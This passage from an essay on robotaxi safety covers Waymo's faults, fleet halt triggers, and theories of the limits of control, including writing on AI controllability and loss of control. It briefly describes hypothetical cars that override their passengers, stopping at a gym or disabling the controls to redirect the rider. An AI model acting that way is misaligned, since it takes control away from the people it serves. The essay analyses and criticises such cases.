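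The June update didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. The recalls list 13 incidents in spring and 11 in autumn, but without the number of freeway miles or closures, nobody can tell whether the rate fell. Counting cars can also mislead. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones. An engineer testing a correction should count the closures the cars encountered, so that seven incidents on one night aren't treated as seven independent failures.

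### Changing the behaviour or narrowing the domain

After a serious fault, an operator can change what the cars have learned or keep them out of the situations they handle badly. Changing the behaviour preserves the service, but it takes weeks, may break something else and is hard to verify. The operator can keep the cars out of those situations within hours, and can confirm from their positions the same day that they are staying within the new limits.

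A restriction works only if the car can tell when it applies without using the faulty ability. The car can follow "stay off freeways" with only a map, and "don't drive during school bus hours" with only a clock and a school calendar. But to follow "stay out of closed lanes", it has to recognise a closed lane, which Waymo's cars had failed to do. Road authorities can supply a list of planned closures, but it won't include a lane closed by a crash five minutes ago.

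Waymo has combined the two approaches. In spring 2026 its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a final remedy.

Narrowing the domain has drawbacks, which are the best argument for Waymo's refusal in Austin. Suppose the hypothetical operator drives 40% of its miles during school bus hours. Stopping during those hours for three school weeks would remove about 411,000 miles of driving. Waymo's record implies about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so if people drove all those miles instead, there might be one more injury crash. But the operator would avoid about three illegal passes, any of which could kill a child but very probably wouldn't.

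That calculation probably overstates the harm of stopping the fleet, because some passengers would take a bus and nobody would drive the miles that robotaxis travel empty. It also assumes the operator must choose between full service and none. Koopman suggests Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the online apps that show where school buses are. Keeping the cars off streets where a school bus is due would prevent most of the violations and remove far fewer miles of service than a full stop. An operator that rejects even this should have to explain why in writing.

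### Who can halt a fleet, and how fast

The operator can act fastest, because it controls the cars and has the logs. Other people depend on what the operator tells them and on their own legal powers.

| Who acted | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety committee | Restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026 | One day after seven cars entered closed lanes |
| California DMV | Barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 | Six days after three cars entered a closure |
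| Waymo's engineers | Corrected the school bus fault in every car | 56 days after the first known event |
| NHTSA | Opened a query into the school bus correction | Almost a year after the correction |

The Austin school district isn't in the table because it couldn't halt anything. It could only report violations, ask Waymo to stop and threaten legal action. The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations but can't enforce them. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told Blad that federal law covers vehicle safety, not drivers, so it is up to the states to regulate how the cars behave in traffic.

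California can restrict a company's permit, and Koopman thinks other states should have something like the points system for human licences. Repeated dangerous driving would then force a company to stop operating or to avoid the situation its cars can't handle. This seems sensible, but the limits would have to account for miles driven, because a fleet of 4,000 cars will collect more points than one driver even if it drives far better.

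An operator may also be able to reinstall the previous version. Waymo traced its school bus fault to a particular release, so reinstalling the earlier version might have removed the fault sooner than the new correction did. But the earlier version would have brought back its own faults, and it may not have worked with newer maps. The operator should keep the last good version tested and ready to install so that it has this option in an emergency.

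### Stopping without blocking the city

Halting the fleet can also cause harm. When Waymo's cars stood waiting for helpers during San Francisco's power failure, they delayed an ambulance and blocked fire crews. An order to halt therefore has to specify how the cars should stop.

The invented operator has 200 of its 500 cars on the road at the busiest time. If all 200 stop in their lanes and ten recovery crews each need half an hour per car, the last car will block its street for ten hours. If the cars instead finish their trips and accept no new passengers, most of them could be parked within half an hour. At an average of 15 mph, they would drive at most 1,500 more miles. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles, that adds about a 1.5% chance of another failure.

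For most faults, it is better to let the cars finish their trips. Stopping at once makes sense only if every further minute of driving is dangerous, for instance if an intruder is sending commands to the cars. Even then, a car on a freeway or a railway crossing should leave it first if it can.

The operator should agree in advance with the fire service on places where cars must never stop, such as outside fire stations and hospital entrances. Dispatchers need to see where every halted car is and have a number to call to get one moved. A halt order can't reach a car that has lost its connection, so engineers should program the cars to finish their trip and park once they have been out of contact for a set time.

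### Written triggers for the invented operator

Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating when there is proof that its cars break the law. The company should set these criteria before anything goes wrong, because after an incident a fix is nearly always on the way, and waiting one more week will seem reasonable every time.

| Trigger | Action | Deadline |
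|---|---|---|
| One credible report that a car passed a stopped school bus | Search the whole fleet's logs for similar events | 24 hours |
| Two such violations within four school weeks | Keep cars off streets where a school bus is due | Before the next school run |
| One car enters a closed freeway lane or ignores a police officer's signal to stop on a freeway | Take all cars off freeways | One hour |
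| A car moves with a person trapped under it | Finish current trips and halt the fleet | Ten minutes |
| Evidence that an outsider can send commands to the cars | Stop every car at the nearest safe place | At once |

The duty manager should have the authority to take any of these actions without asking the product team, and should tell the consultant and the regulator the same day. Only a named executive should be able to cancel an action, and only in writing.

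The second trigger shows how to choose a threshold. If violations average one a week, there is a 91% chance of at least two in four weeks. If they average one every ten weeks, the chance is only 6%, so the trigger would seldom impose the restriction because of bad luck. A threshold of one violation would act sooner, but at the lower rate it would go off in about a third of four-week periods. Some operators may think the extra restrictions are justified to protect children.

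Lifting a restriction is harder, because cars that stay away from school buses provide no evidence of whether they now stop for them. The operator could send its 20 supervised test cars out during school bus hours, but they would need 75 school weeks to have as many encounters as the whole fleet of 500 has in three.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from staged tests and from paired scenes, in which the car must wait for a bus with its stop arm out and pass the same bus when it is parked with its signals off. If the results are good, the operator can lift the restriction for 50 cars and then for the rest, keeping the trigger in force. The consultant's hold should apply to this decision as well as to new versions, because lifting the restriction sends the cars back to the streets where they failed.

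## Where control runs out

Even if the invented operator tests every version, specifies what triggers a halt and keeps enough helpers on duty, its cars will still meet situations nobody planned for. Writers in cybernetics, sociology, mathematics and AI safety have argued that nobody can fully control a sufficiently complex system. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, some of which fit a driving system much better than others.

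### More situations than responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, put a number on the problem with his law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces D kinds of situation and has R responses. Suppose also that any one response leads to a different outcome in each kind of situation. Then

number of distinct outcomes ≥ D ÷ R

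A controller with five responses to 100 kinds of situation will produce at least 20 distinct outcomes. Each response can produce a given outcome in only one kind of situation, so five responses can produce it in at most five. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller fails in at least 95 kinds of situation, whichever responses it chooses.

On the road, one response often works in many situations. Braking to a stop prevents a collision whether the obstacle is a lorry, a fallen tree or a child. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for disturbances that the system absorbs by itself, with an extra term, K:

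V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, situations and responses. If every response has the same result in 20 kinds of situation, K is the logarithm of 20, and five responses could in principle be enough for all 100 situations.

The law therefore doesn't prove that a car with few responses must be dangerous, but it does give a consultant a reason to check where an all-purpose response stops working. Stopping, for example, is the wrong response on a railway crossing or outside a fire station. If the software treats two situations alike when they need different responses, it will get at least one of them wrong.

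The law also helps to explain why developers use learning, since a network can choose among far more paths than engineers could write rules for. The people supervising it have much less variety. Ashby showed that a regulator can't remove more disturbance than its communication channel can carry information about, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. In the city-wide emergency, the operator's cars send 67 questions a minute and the six helpers answer six between them, a gap that better judgement wouldn't close.

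### Does a good controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a stronger claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If that were true in the everyday sense of "model", nobody could control a driving system without an accurate picture of how it works.

Their proof counts a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The argument runs as follows:

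1. Take a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy.
2. Suppose that in some situation it chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common would lower the entropy further, which contradicts step 1.
3. In each situation, then, all the responses it uses lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one of them and drop the rest.
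4. What remains is a rule that assigns one response to each situation. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A car that brakes in every situation also follows such a rule. The proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that more complex ones, which they consider unnecessarily so, may do equally well without being models. Their measure of success is also odd, because a car that crashed in the same way on every trip would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

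*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) repeats the criticism that the definitions are loose and the proof doesn't clearly establish the main claim. It points to a more rigorous result from control engineering, the internal model principle. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbance must contain a working copy of whatever generates the disturbance, but street traffic is far from meeting those assumptions.

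In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a replacement theorem: if a system can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs about those surroundings and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the system.

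None of this shows that a network that drives well contains a readable picture of the street, or that a consultant must understand θ before anyone can control the fleet. Nesti and colleagues' monitor stopped a rover using only lidar distances.

Conant and Ashby also make a more useful distinction here, between regulation that waits for an error and regulation that responds to its cause. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. The cow's skin can also detect cold air and trigger a response before the blood temperature changes. Waiting for an error always leaves some errors, while responding to the cause could in principle leave none. A consultant should therefore prefer keeping cars off streets where a school bus is due to restricting the fleet after two illegal passes, wherever the operator can get the bus timetable.

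### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't follow at the time, which lets small failures combine. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next so quickly that failures spread before anyone can step in. Adding a safety device may make matters worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

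The Cruise crash of October 2023 fits this description well. The car probably pulled over only because it both misclassified the impact and had an error in its map, and it moved off too soon for any remote helper to stop it.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits this explanation much less well, because Uber's managers could have kept a second person in the car and watched the drivers' videos without understanding any hidden interactions.

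A lone robotaxi is also more loosely coupled than a nuclear reactor, because it can usually stop and wait, while a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. A fleet of 500 cars is more tightly coupled than a lone car, since they all share the same software version, maps and pool of helpers. During San Francisco's power failure, a precaution that had worked for a small fleet created a queue that stopped cars all over the city.

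The weak point in Perrow's theory is that it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. An accident can be inevitable in his sense and still happen only once in a century, so a manager can't use the theory to judge whether the risk over the next six weeks is acceptable.

### Leveson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control that people can look for and design against. In her view, a system is safe while somebody or something keeps it within stated limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate. Every component may have worked as intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply her method to systems that contain AI. The analyst works through four steps:

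1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third step uses four standard questions. Here they are for one command, stopping the car, with cases that have already happened:

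| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the car needs it | A remote helper wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, and the car drove past |
| It comes when it does harm | Waymo cars waiting at dark traffic lights hindered emergency crews |
| It comes at the wrong time | Uber's software suppressed emergency braking for one second |
| It lasts for the wrong time | Cruise's robotaxi stopped, then moved off with a woman underneath |

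Filling in the table is easy with hindsight, but an engineer could have asked "what if the stop ends too soon?" without foreseeing a hit-and-run driver, a side-impact error or a faulty map. The best answer to Perrow is that people can guard against a dangerous command without predicting every combination of failures that could lead to it.

Many of the causes in the fourth step lie with people. A controller's beliefs about the thing under control, which Barrett and colleagues call a "process model", can go out of date when the software or its surroundings change. A release manager who knows one version well may be wrong about the next. People may also relax a safeguard after a quiet period that was only luck, or hesitate to switch off a service they depend on. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever something changes. They also cite Leveson's warning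 against fixing only the event that set off an accident, because the organisation that let its controls decay will have another.

Their evidence for the method is limited. They worked through an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, and covered only a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system already in use. They accept that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Leveson's approach gives good reason to think that many "normal" accidents are preventable, but it can't show that none will remain.

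### What no program can check

Mathematics seems to set a harder limit. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or none does.

For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever commands full acceleration. Suppose one could. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected, then commands full acceleration if P finishes. The algorithm's answer for the new program would show whether P ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

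Rice's theorem rules out a single checking method that works for all programs, but engineers may still be able to check a particular car, because they have to check only one version at a time. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any version that gets that result. A car's computer has finite memory and has to produce a path within a fraction of a second, so the question of whether it ever finishes has a definite answer.

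In practice, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A colour image with a million pixels has about 10^7,200,000 possible versions. Engineers can sometimes prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once, but Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this is NP-complete for a common type of network, so in the worst case the time needed probably grows exponentially with the network's size. "Endangers no pedestrian" is also hard to write as a property of a program, because it depends on what the pedestrian does.

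An engineer can prove that a few lines of code will never pass on a speed command above 30 mph, whatever the neural network sends. The proof covers only the command, so someone still has to test whether the car obeys it on a steep hill. A consultant who hears that "AI can't be verified" should ask which part of the system and which property the speaker means.

### "Please stop the car!"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people face a choice between control and safety. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

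| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for a command, and stops at the gym because a workout would do the passenger good |

People sometimes give dangerous orders, so a machine that obeys them literally is unsafe. A machine that makes all the decisions leaves people without control. Yampolskiy concludes that no option provides both safety and control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of control that fall between these extremes, in which a system with more freedom to interpret requests is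 safer but harder to predict.

The size of this trade-off depends on the command. Suppose the passenger is on a freeway at 65 mph and there is a safe shoulder 400 metres ahead. Under implicit control, the car takes at least 14 seconds to get there. She gives up control over where the car is for a few seconds, but another vehicle is much less likely to hit her from behind. She still gets what she asked for, which she doesn't in the gym example because nobody consulted her.

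Aligned control can also fail less obviously, when the car misjudges what the passenger wants. If she wants to get out because another passenger is threatening her, a rest stop ten miles away is a terrible choice. The car could announce where it intends to stop and let her choose an earlier place.

An operator can use different kinds of control for different decisions. The car should treat a police officer's signal to stop as almost explicit control, and a passenger's request to stop as implicit control. "Take me to a hospital" calls for some interpretation, since the passenger probably wants the emergency entrance. The choice of destination should never be delegated to the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a car that disables its controls and tells John to help at a wreck. Many people would object to this because it comes close to delegation.

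Yampolskiy's general conclusion also concerns a different machine, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he deliberately analyses as the worst case. He grants that people can verify and fully control a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. A version of the driving software lies between the two, because it doesn't rewrite itself on the road but is far too large to verify completely.

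Even for advanced systems, the choice may be less stark than he suggests. Uuk and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly shared its developers' aims would remain controllable, and that safety measures might control one that didn't. Safety measures matter more here because no developer can show that a driving network is perfectly aligned. The Simplex design is one example. Control also doesn't guarantee safety. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) notes that people often make unsafe choices themselves.

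### Gaining control by giving it up

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci claims that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it" (quoted in van de Poel and Sand, 2023, *Responsibility beyond Control*). He argues that people want control over traffic deaths and that software is better than they are at controlling a car, so if they care about the result, they should let the software drive.

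The passenger gives up control over the steering but may gain control over whether she arrives unhurt. This sounds paradoxical mainly because we use the word "control" for both. Waymo's injury record supports the claim about safety for the streets where its cars drive.

But the gain depends on evidence that Di Nucci takes for granted. The software has to be better at the particular task in its operating domain, and Waymo's cars were not reliably better at recognising closed freeway lanes. Somebody must also be able to notice when the software gets worse and take the task back. And whoever gives up control isn't always the one who gains it. A city that allows robotaxis may have fewer injuries but lose some of its power to keep its streets clear for fire engines.

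Someone who delegates a task can still be responsible for it. Van de Poel and Sand consider the director of a public transport company, who can't prevent every accident and isn't expected to stop a storm or a terrorist attack. She is still responsible for passengers' safety if she knows a workable way to keep them safe, such as hiring qualified drivers and inspecting the vehicles, and if she can monitor it and intervene so that it works in normal circumstances.

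A robotaxi executive can meet the same conditions without predicting what the network will do at each junction. It is harder to decide which circumstances count as "normal". A storm may excuse the executive, but five funeral processions a day are normal in the hypothetical operator's city.

In another of their cases, three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the amounts are enough to poison it. None of them could have saved the lake by holding back alone, yet it seems wrong to excuse all three. Release committees can create a similar excuse. If two of three signatures are enough and all three managers sign, each can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. Since everyone on the committee can use this excuse, a consultant should name one accountable person.

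Responsibility can also come before control. Van de Poel and Sand describe a resident who worries about neighbourhood traffic she has no power over. She can reasonably take responsibility for making it safer if she has good reason to think she can acquire the means, for example by winning a seat on the city council. A consultant who signs up before seeing the logs is in a similar position. Her commitment is reasonable while she can expect to get access, and she should withdraw it if the operator refuses.

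### What the consultant can still do

When the operator cannot control a hazard, the consultant can recommend changing the system until the remaining problem is small enough. None of the arguments above rules this out.

**Narrowing the domain** reduces the number of situations the controller has to deal with. In Ashby's example, cutting 100 kinds of situation to 40 lowers the minimum number of outcomes from 20 to 8. The cut has to remove situations the cars handle badly. Staying off freeways avoids closed freeway lanes, for example, but the cars would still encounter funerals.

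**Lowering speed** loosens the coupling by giving software and people more time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 20 mph, it stops with about 2.5 metres to spare. From 30 mph, it hits her at about 22 mph. Slower trips cost money, and a car doing 20 mph on a fast road is itself a hazard, so a lower limit suits residential streets better than main roads.

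Simpler interfaces leave engineers fewer interactions to examine. If ten components can all affect one another, there are 45 pairs to check, but with six components there are 15. The operator could send the cars one list of closed streets instead of separate feeds for funerals, school buses and roadworks, each with its own rules. An error in that list would affect all three, so somebody has to check it more carefully. Each question to a remote helper should also cover only one fact.

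Suppose the operator wants to add freeways, but the cars can't reliably recognise a closed lane and the lists of planned closures are incomplete. Driving more slowly isn't a solution when other traffic is doing 65 mph. The consultant should refuse to approve the expansion and use the hold, even if the fleet's overall crash rate looks excellent.

Refusing a new version is more complicated, because the old one stays on the road with its own faults. The written objection should therefore state whether the operator may keep running the old version and, if so, on which streets and until what date.
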